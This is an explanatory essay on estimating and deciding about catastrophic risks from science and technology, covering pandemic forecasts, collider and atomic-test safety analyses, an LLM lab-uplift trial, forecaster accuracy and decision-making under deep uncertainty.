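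For d, Clancy uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people forecast and debated long-run disasters. His figures come from up to 89 superforecasters, who have strong records on short-term questions, and 14 biosecurity experts. The median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years, and the median expert gave 10.25 percent. He considers these the best forecasts available, though not necessarily correct.

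He adjusts them for the chance that AI transforms the world first, and assumes that a pandemic killing between 1 and 10 percent of people kills 2 percent on average. The extra annual risk of death is then 0.0021 percent on the superforecasters' figures and 0.0385 percent on the experts'. He calculates that the superforecasters' risk is like an additional covid-19, at its 2021 death toll, every 48 years, and the experts' is like one every two and a half years.

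The table shows how much good an average dollar spent on science does, compared with giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Assumption about engineered pandemics | Simple health model | More realistic health model |
|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters' risk | 326 | 68 |
| Experts' risk | 239 | 48 |
| Extra annual risk of death at which the return is zero | 0.15 percent | 0.13 percent |

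In the simple model, a year without science permanently lowers population growth, and people who are never born count as a loss. The realistic model assumes that the number of births is the same whether or not science pauses for a year, and that medical gains shrink as lifespans approach 120 years. Clancy prefers the realistic model and estimates the return at 60 to 70.

The danger's start date makes little difference. If the danger would start next year unless science paused, the experts' return in the simple model falls only from 239 to 227. If the necessary discoveries already exist, so the danger has begun regardless, the return is 305, because a pause no longer improves safety.

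Several inputs are rough. Clancy assumes that a one-year pause would halve a year's progress in technologies that rest directly on science and slow those that rest on it indirectly by a fifth, and he admits that part of this is arbitrary. But his conclusion about ordinary mortality leaves a wide margin for error, because in the realistic model the benefits would have to fall to about a quarter of his estimate before the harm the experts forecast outweighed them. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, has released several evaluations of the study, including Hinge's *Evaluation 1* (2024) and Lewis's *Evaluation 3* (2024), along with Clancy's *Authors' response* (2024).

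### When extinction is possible

The margin of science's benefits over its harms disappears if a pandemic could end civilisation. Clancy gives no single level of extinction risk above which science does more harm than good, because that level depends on the value of the future. He measures that value in units equal to the welfare of everyone alive today over one year.

In the realistic model, his results imply that a year of science is worth 0.02 to 0.03 of these units. Starting the time of perils a year early reduces expected value by roughly the annual extinction risk multiplied by the value of the future. If the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare, the expected harm from a year of science therefore exceeds its benefit once the annual extinction risk passes a threshold between 0.002 and 0.003 percent. The forecasts imply an annual extinction risk of about 0.00016 percent for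 the superforecasters and 0.023 percent for the experts, a 143-fold difference.

| Value of the future, in years of present welfare | Annual extinction risk at which science stops paying | Worth continuing on the superforecasters' figures? | On the experts' figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 to 0.06 percent | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.002 to 0.003 percent | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 to 0.0003 percent | Yes | No |
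| 100,000 | 0.00002 to 0.00003 percent | No | No |

The switching point is 95 years under the experts' forecasts and about 19,000 years under the superforecasters'. If life continued much as it is now, with incomes growing by 1 percent a year, a future worth 95 years would correspond to a discount rate of 1.4 percent, and one worth 19,000 years to a rate of 0.05 percent. The lowest long-run rate in the 2023 version of Circular A-4 was 1.1 percent. An agency using that rate would pause science if it believed the experts and continue if it believed the superforecasters.

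Clancy gives the superforecasters a 75 percent chance of being right. If the experts are right, he sees a 50 percent chance that it is too late for science to affect the danger. If it is not too late, he sees a 50 percent chance that faster science would reduce the danger. These estimates imply about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

He declines to turn this into an expected value because he distrusts models so far from historical experience, but the calculation is worth doing. A 6 percent chance of the experts' extinction risk averages about 0.0014 percent a year. That is enough to outweigh the benefits of science if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. By his numbers, though, there is an equal chance that the experts are right and faster science would lower the risk, which could cancel the loss.

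### Getting through danger sooner

Science might end the time of perils. Research funding tends to go to whatever is killing people, and Clancy notes that about 5 percent of new academic papers after May 2020 were related to covid-19. The experts' forecasts in the tournament also weakly support this possibility, because they imply that the annual chance of a major engineered pandemic will fall from 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13 percent after that.

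But an extra year of progress lowers total risk only if the added science offsets the added time at risk. In Clancy's model, the time of perils lasts 50 years on average, so starting it a year early adds 2 percent to the time at risk. The extra science must cut the annual extinction risk by about 2 percent. That is a large cut compared with the effect of science on ordinary mortality, which a typical year of science lowers by only about 0.26 percent.

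Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more optimistic about speed. In their first model, the hazard rate δ depends only on A, the level of technology. Total hazard is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the speed of progress, so 1/Ȧ is the time it takes to pass through each level. Acceleration may bring humanity to a dangerous level sooner, but humanity also leaves it sooner. If technology will eventually make the world safe, faster progress lowers total hazard. If it won't, a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed, so acceleration cannot make one more likely. Permanent stagnation also ends in catastrophe, because the hazard never stops. Returning the world to 1924 might lower the hazard rate for a while, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

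The claim about an unsafe future is weaker than it sounds, because the model counts only whether a catastrophe ever happens, not when. People facing an eventual catastrophe would still rather it happened in 1,000 years than in 100, and faster progress towards more dangerous levels of technology shortens the time they have.

The model also leaves out step hazard, which the paper adds later. Faster progress adds risk if this hazard rises more than proportionally with the number of experiments under way. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate may then be finite but stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard (quoted in 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy*, 2026). They add in the abstract that this rate "may easily be high". The result is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it does not rule out a slowdown, since the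 safest rate could be positive and still well below the current one.

Suppose the state hazard is 0.2 percent a year for 50 years, and then one step with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe ends the danger. The chance of surviving both is e^(−0.1) × 0.95, or 86 percent, so the total risk is about 14 percent. Doubling the speed halves the time at risk and cuts the total to about 10 percent. But if the faster pace also doubles the step hazard, the total is again about 14 percent. The last column shows the same calculation with a state hazard one-tenth as large.

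| Speed | Step hazard | Total risk with a state hazard of 0.2 percent a year | Total risk with 0.02 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 50 years | 5 percent | 14.0 percent | 5.9 percent |
| Double, with equal care | 5 percent | 9.6 percent | 5.5 percent |
| Double, with less care | 10 percent | 14.4 percent | 10.4 percent |
| Half, with more care | 2.5 percent | 20.2 percent | 4.4 percent |

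Even a slowdown that halves the step hazard raises total risk when the state hazard is high, but the same slowdown is the safest choice in the table when the state hazard is low. Both results assume that the step ends the state hazard. If that hazard continued at the same rate afterwards, taking the step sooner would not reduce total risk.

The effect of faster progress also depends on whether protection speeds up along with danger. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own examples, protective tools and policies improve on a fixed schedule, and accelerating everything else reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero. Clancy similarly worries that faster progress in biology could give terrorists new weapons before AI, developing separately, provides a defence.

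Models of AI development in which safety knowledge builds up over time favour delay for this reason. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts from the same 75 percent risk at full speed as Gan's model, a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and splits that hazard equally between state and step hazard. A year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later level to 36 percent of what it would have been. If that year carried no risk, cumulative hazard would fall to 0.50 and the chance of catastrophe to 39 percent. The result depends on how fast safety research reduces the hazard. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same rate, which it derives from a judgement about risk rather than from measurements.

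### Why risk might rise and then fall

Faster progress helps most if it makes humanity safe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that wealth could do this. Economists have long suggested that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. Existential risk could follow the same pattern.

In the paper's second model, technology allows a maximum consumption of A, and society chooses the fraction x of it to consume. It gives up the rest for safety, for instance through bans on risky processes or spending on pandemic detection. The hazard rate is proportional to

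A^α × x^β, with β greater than both α and 1.

Better technology always raises the hazard if x stays the same. Suppose α = 1, β = 2, and technology becomes four times as advanced. If society still consumes everything it can, the hazard quadruples. If it consumes only a third of what it can, society becomes both safer and richer, because the hazard falls to 4 × 1/9, or 44 percent of its original level, and consumption rises to 4 × 1/3, or a third more than before.

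As in Jones's model, a poor society may prefer to pursue growth without giving any of it up for safety, while a richer one spends more on safety. If the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough as people get richer, the yearly risk of catastrophe eventually falls so fast that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. Faster progress then makes the safe period arrive sooner, and the prospect of a better future gives people a reason to be more careful now.

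The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such a safe period is coming. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he points out that people who believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important need to assume that the risk will soon become very low. He considers this assumption poorly supported.

The benefit of removing this century's extinction risk depends on the risk in later centuries. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries, and removing this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 1 percent in every century, removing this century's risk also adds one century, raising the expectation from 99 to 100. But if the risk is 20 percent now and 0.1 percent in every later century, removing this century's risk raises the expectation from 800 centuries to 1,000. The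 objection therefore applies as much to a slowdown meant to protect a very long future as to an acceleration.

According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils. He objected to Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, in which risk depends on consumption, because the most worrying risks seem to come from the growth of technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that the time of perils has mostly lacked a strong defence, but they believe their newer model survives his criticism.

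Technology does now raise the hazard directly in the model, but the paper still assumes, rather than shows, that safety stays affordable, because it sets β greater than α. If α were 2 and β were 1, a fourfold advance in technology would multiply the hazard by 16. To bring the hazard back down, people would have to consume one-sixteenth of what was possible, which is a quarter of their original consumption. Progress would therefore make them either poorer or less safe.

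Some evidence suggests that rich societies buy more safety. Clancy reports that health has taken a growing share of spending and research, and that the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But someone who pays for a heart operation gets most of the benefit, while a country that pays to prevent a global pandemic shares the benefit with the whole world. Wealth could therefore increase spending on hospitals for decades without increasing spending on pandemic prevention nearly as much.

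### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

*Differential technology development* means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, instead of speeding up or slowing down everything. Suppose a tool for engineering pathogens will arrive in 10 years and a reliable defence in 20, with a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe in each year between.

| Policy | Years without a defence | Risk of catastrophe |
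|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 4.9 percent |
| Both arrive in four-fifths of the time | 8 | 3.9 percent |
| Only the defence arrives five years earlier | 5 | 2.5 percent |
| Only the tool arrives five years earlier | 15 | 7.2 percent |
| Both arrive five years earlier | 10 | 4.9 percent |

Bringing the defence forward by five years halves the risk. But if research on the defence also reveals how to build the tool, both may arrive early and the gain is lost, as the last row shows. Assessors therefore have to predict the side effects of research as well as its intended results.

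In a 1955 article that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could do this. He thought useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate for more than a decade. Clancy replies that even a few years of separation could be valuable if transformative AI arrives soon. In the example above, getting a defence two years earlier lowers the risk from 4.9 to 3.9 percent, as much as speeding everything up by a quarter.

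Assessors also have to forecast when people will have the protection. By Clancy's estimates, a new technology takes about 54 years to reach the average person, but an engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks or months. A vaccine available only in rich countries would leave many people unprotected. If the knowledge behind a weapon is already public, delaying further research on it may achieve nothing, while work on the defence remains useful.

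### Several catastrophes at once

A society usually faces several possible catastrophes, and it cannot decide what to do about each one separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show why in *Averting Catastrophes*, using an example of two disasters that are certain to happen unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption, so together they would cut it to a quarter. The example assumes that utility has a curvature of 2, as in Jones's middle case.

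If only one disaster threatened, society would give up as much as 33 percent of its consumption, now and later, to prevent it. With the second in the background, it would give up 40 percent, because the future looks poorer and each unit of consumption saved is worth more. Now suppose that preventing either disaster costs 35 percent. Each project is worth more than its cost, so a separate cost-benefit test would approve both. Total welfare comes out as follows:

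- −5 if society prevents neither,
- −4.62 if it prevents one,
- −4.73 if it prevents both.

The best choice is to prevent only one catastrophe. After paying for the first project, society would give up at most 33 percent of its remaining consumption for the second, which is less than the project costs. It can also be a mistake to start with the project that offers the most benefit relative to its cost. In a case with three catastrophes, preventing the first offers by far the most, yet the best policy is to prevent the second and third and accept the first.

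Giving up a major technology is a large sacrifice. A ban that looks worthwhile when considered alone may not be worthwhile for a society that is already giving up a great deal to prevent other disasters.

Martin and Pindyck's disasters reduce consumption but leave people alive. Extinction risks interact in the opposite way. Suppose there are two, each with a hazard of 1 percent a year, and all other risks add 0.1 percent. Humanity can then expect to survive for about 48 years. Removing one of the two raises this to 91 years, a gain of 43, but removing both raises it to 1,000. If each removal required giving up the equivalent of 100 years of present welfare, an assessor who considered them one at a time would reject both, even though removing both would gain about 950 years in exchange for 200.

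## How can the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe be estimated?

All the calculations so far start from a probability of catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires, but an unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases to count, so an assessor has to use less direct evidence. The assessor may be able to use physics to show that a disaster is impossible or very unlikely, or use history to find how often something similar has happened. If neither settles the matter, the assessor can break the path to disaster into steps and measure some of them, or ask experts and skilled forecasters for their judgement.

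### Igniting the atmosphere

In the 1940s, physicists working on the first atomic bombs asked whether an explosion could set the air or the oceans on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can release energy when they react. If a bomb made a pocket of air hot enough, these reactions might heat the surrounding air and spread across the planet. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said this would be "the ultimate catastrophe", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. He thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the risk.

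The physicists' calculations ruled out the danger, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. The written report, LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, came later. The Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences dates it to April 1946.

The three physicists argued that burning can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Hot air loses energy mainly as radiation from its electrons, and most of this radiation escapes because air is so transparent. Wherever the physicists were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that made ignition more likely, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. They found it disquieting that the margin narrowed as the temperature rose. But only bombs far larger than any then planned could heat enough air, and another source of energy loss would make a chain reaction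 impossible even with such bombs. They still allowed a distant chance that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and they recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have called off the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

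The physicist Adrian Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in LA-602 from which to derive such a figure. He infers that Compton did state the figure, since Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account. Hans Bethe, a leading theorist on the project, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe considered the analysis definitive and thought it therefore allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities.

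Bethe's physical argument implies that the risk is zero if the physics in LA-602 is right and the report covers every way the burning could spread. But the report contains no estimate of the probability that either condition fails.

### The collider debate

A similar fear arose in the late 1990s, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York began experiments at its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark. Some physicists had suggested that *strange matter*, which contains a third kind, might be more stable. If so, a collision might create a negatively charged strangelet (a small lump of strange matter). It would attract ordinary nuclei and convert them until the whole Earth was strange matter. Kent says that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against this convincing, but two groups also looked for evidence that depended less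 on theory.

Cosmic rays have been producing collisions similar to those in a particle collider throughout the universe for billions of years, which provides evidence about the collider's risk. Suppose the Moon has undergone a million times as many such collisions as the collider will ever produce. If the collider's whole programme had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a runaway reaction, the Moon would almost certainly have been destroyed long ago. Its survival suggests that the risk is not much above one in a million.

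The real calculation is harder because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would hit the Moon at great speed and might break up, whereas one made in a collider could be moving slowly. The results therefore depend on assumptions about how strangelets behave. Wit Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to limit the probability of catastrophe over ten years of operation, and their limits ranged from 1 in 50 billion to about 1 in 100,000. Arnon Dar and colleagues considered strangelets created in open space, which magnetic fields would slow down and newly forming stars would absorb. If these strangelets were dangerous, they would destroy stars, and astronomers would see more stellar explosions than they do. Dar's main limit was 2 in 100 million over ten years.

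Kent replied that a limit of 2 in 100 million is not small when the loss is everyone. With six billion people alive, it allows

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

The weakest of Busza's limits on the probability of a catastrophe allows 60,000 expected deaths, calculated by multiplying that probability by the world's population. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and risk analysts normally treat a gamble on a huge loss as at least as bad as a certain loss equal to its average. Alvaro de Rujula, a member of Dar's group, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

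Dar's group had also claimed that its limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year programmes, and 50 million times the limit of 2 in 100 million per programme is 1, so the limit allows a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point. Busza's group had at first described even a limit of 1 in 5,000 as a comfortable margin of error, but it withdrew the remark after Kent's criticism and relied on the theoretical arguments instead.

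Kent then asked what limit would be consistent with other policies. British rules on nuclear waste capped the risk of killing about five people at one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to the whole world population gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 per year, or 1 in 10^22 if future generations count too. Some physicists instead compared the collider's risk with the risk of extinction from asteroids, which Kent puts at 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year. He rejected this comparison because an unavoidable natural risk does not normally justify imposing an avoidable one on other people.

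Kent's reply is a strong objection to relying on the astrophysical limit alone. It gives no reason to think that the collider was dangerous, because 120 deaths is the maximum that the limit allows, not an estimate. Kent stressed that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Whether current theory is correct, and whether physicists have applied it correctly, is the subject of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They point out that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The overall probability is

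P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. Almost all of this comes from the second term, so making the calculation more precise would barely change the total, as the second row of the table shows.

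| Calculated risk | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

This is why very small published probabilities deserve little weight by themselves. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk that the risk of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was below 1 in 10^40. Even with that figure, the overall risk would still be one in a million under the assumptions in the first row.

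How often are scientific arguments flawed? Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Retraction catches only the worst mistakes, so serious flaws are probably more common. Physics may have a lower rate, but it isn't immune. The paper distinguishes three ways to fail:

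- **The theory is inadequate.** Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.
- **The model leaves something out.** In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers at Los Alamos predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
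- **The calculation contains a mistake.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Castle Bravo is the most worrying of these cases, because it came from the same laboratory as LA-602 and its designers knew the stakes were high. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain a mistake. Dar's argument has about 30 steps, and if each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3 percent.

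Extra uncertainty could as easily lower a calculated risk of 50 percent as raise it, but if the calculated risk is one in a billion, nearly any other value would be higher. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for it to do so, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even with a 90 percent chance that they are wrong, the risk in the example would be about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

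The main weakness of this method is that the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is usually a guess. A flaw in a safety report does not make a disaster likely, because the feared phenomenon may still not exist. In the last row of the table, lowering that guess to one in a million removes nearly all of the correction. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues show that if society tolerated 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent to stay within that limit. They thought it too bold to assume this without a supporting argument, but admitted that nobody has much idea what the probability is.

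A more practical response is to add independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano take roughly this approach in their safety analysis of the LHC. They first argue that any microscopic black hole would evaporate. If that is wrong, stable black holes made by cosmic rays should carry an electric charge, which would make them interact with matter and stop inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival would be evidence of safety. If stable black holes lost their charge, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments depend on physics, so their failures are not fully independent, but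 a single mistake would probably not defeat them all.

### Records written by survivors

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are, so the argument was wrong to treat the Earth's survival as evidence that planets are not easily destroyed.

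If 1,000 civilisations each faced a 50 percent chance of extinction every century, about one would be left after ten centuries. Its historians would look back on a thousand years without an extinction, just as they would if the risk had been zero. If they treated that record as an ordinary sample, they would conclude that the risk was low, and they would probably be wrong, because the civilisations whose records would have shown a higher risk no longer exist.

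Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. If cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to happen. The Earth formed too late to fit that pattern well. With this correction, they estimated the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion per year, which is below Dar's limit. The flaw had not hidden a real danger, but nobody could have known that before checking. The new figure also depends on a complex model of how planets form.

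Survivorship bias distorts the record less for disasters that leave most people alive, such as pandemics, wars and laboratory accidents, so assessors can count them. When a theory of a larger risk also predicts how often smaller disasters should happen, Ord and colleagues suggest testing that prediction against the record.

For a new technology, though, the record is usually too short to provide strong evidence about risk. There has been no nuclear war in the roughly 80 years since 1945. If the risk had been 1 percent a year, the chance of such a record would still have been 45 percent, and at 0.1 percent a year it would have been 92 percent. The record therefore about doubles the odds of the lower figure relative to the higher one, which is weak evidence for choosing between estimates that differ tenfold. The technology also keeps changing, so the early years may be a poor guide to later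 ones.

### Breaking the path into steps

Biological weapons have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument, because there is no natural record of how often a person with a new tool will try to start an epidemic and succeed. An assessor can instead estimate the probability of each step in a causal chain. Someone must want to cause an epidemic, obtain the materials, acquire the skills, produce a working pathogen and release it in a way that lets it spread. The risk from one person is the product of these probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

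When an estimate multiplies the probabilities of several steps, small errors in each step compound. Five steps with a 10 percent chance each give an overall probability of 1 in 100,000, while five steps at 20 percent give about 1 in 3,000. Treating the steps as independent can also understate the risk, since a person skilled enough for one step is more likely to manage the next. The product covers only the path that the assessor thought of.

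Experimenters can safely measure some of the steps toward a catastrophe. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet only. For eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

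The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that AI has no effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without it, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

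Other measures were more favourable to AI. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. The researchers afterwards added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI improved performance on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Participants in both groups, however, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

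In a causal chain, an assessor could multiply the estimate for the skills step by about 1.4 and leave the other steps unchanged. But the trial left out several of those steps. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to set one up or obtain the materials. They did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish, and some tasks were easier than the real work. The trial also did not measure how many people would try, or whether a pathogen would spread. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case, because newer models and more practised users may do better.

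The finding also bears on forecasts that treat test scores as a sign of danger. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3 percent annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on such tests, yet beginners gained much less than a factor of five. Both results can be right because the forecast also covers trained people, who are better able to notice a model's mistakes. But a high test score alone is weak evidence that beginners have become more dangerous.

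### What forecasters say and how they have done

When part of a chain cannot be measured, someone has to estimate it by judgment. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, from which Clancy took his pandemic figures, compared experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for many kinds of catastrophe. The first three rows of the table come from the tournament, with AI figures taken from an EA Forum post and pandemic figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The last row comes from a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament.

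| Event | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen by 2100 | 0.85 percent | 1 percent |
| AI kills more than 10 percent of people by 2100 | 12 percent | 2.1 percent |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3 percent | 0.38 percent |
| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62 percent | 70 percent |

The experts and superforecasters nearly agree on the risk from natural pandemics, which have a long record, but their estimates of the risk from AI, which has no such record, differ by a factor of six to eight. The choice of participants may explain part of this gap, since about 42 percent of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

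In the 2026 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI will kill more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10 percent chance if progress is rapid. Because these forecasts depend on a scenario and come from a different panel, they do not show whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022.

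Forecasts of a technology's risk depend on forecasts of its progress, and forecasters have been poor at predicting progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

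Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on mathematics tests but overestimated how much it would help in Hong's laboratory trial. Before the trial, experts and superforecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. This may mean they learned something, but forecasters can also converge on a wrong estimate.

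Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Their success is therefore little evidence that they can predict catastrophes, since a rule that always predicts no change will be right every year until a catastrophe happens.

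Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for odds of one in some number, the median was 1 in 15 million. Experts may be less affected by the format, but an assessor should be wary of a tiny probability from a single survey question.

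The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people's short-term forecasts had been and how much existential risk they predicted. It had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI put the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Forecasters' track records so far do not show which group is closer, so anyone who has to decide now needs a rule for acting on estimates that differ by a factor of more than 160.

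## How should one decide when the probabilities cannot be trusted?

Suppose the possible loss from a technology is 99 times the possible gain, so stopping it is better if the probability of harm exceeds 1 percent. Someone who accepts the worried group's estimate of 20 percent should stop it, and someone who accepts the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent should continue. Averaging the two gives about 10 percent, which neither group believes.

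Decision-makers face *deep uncertainty* when the evidence does not single out one probability distribution. The American government has relied on cost-benefit analysis for major regulations since 1981. But Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) points out that cost-benefit techniques suit harms whose probability analysts can quantify with reasonable confidence, and that decision science has no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes.

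### Sets of probabilities

The economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, treats the difference as a matter of degree. An analyst might know that the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent, know only that it lies between 1 and 10 percent, or be unable to give any range. In the worst case, which Sunstein calls ignorance, the analyst cannot even list the possible harms.

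One old suggestion is to treat every outcome as equally likely when nothing is known about the probabilities. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the resulting probabilities also depend on how the analyst lists the outcomes. If the only outcomes listed are "harmless" and "catastrophic", the chance of catastrophe is set at 50 percent, but adding "mildly harmful" lowers it to 33 percent.

The alternative is to keep every distribution that fits the evidence, an approach called *imprecise probabilities*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set of distributions to a committee whose members each have one precise opinion.

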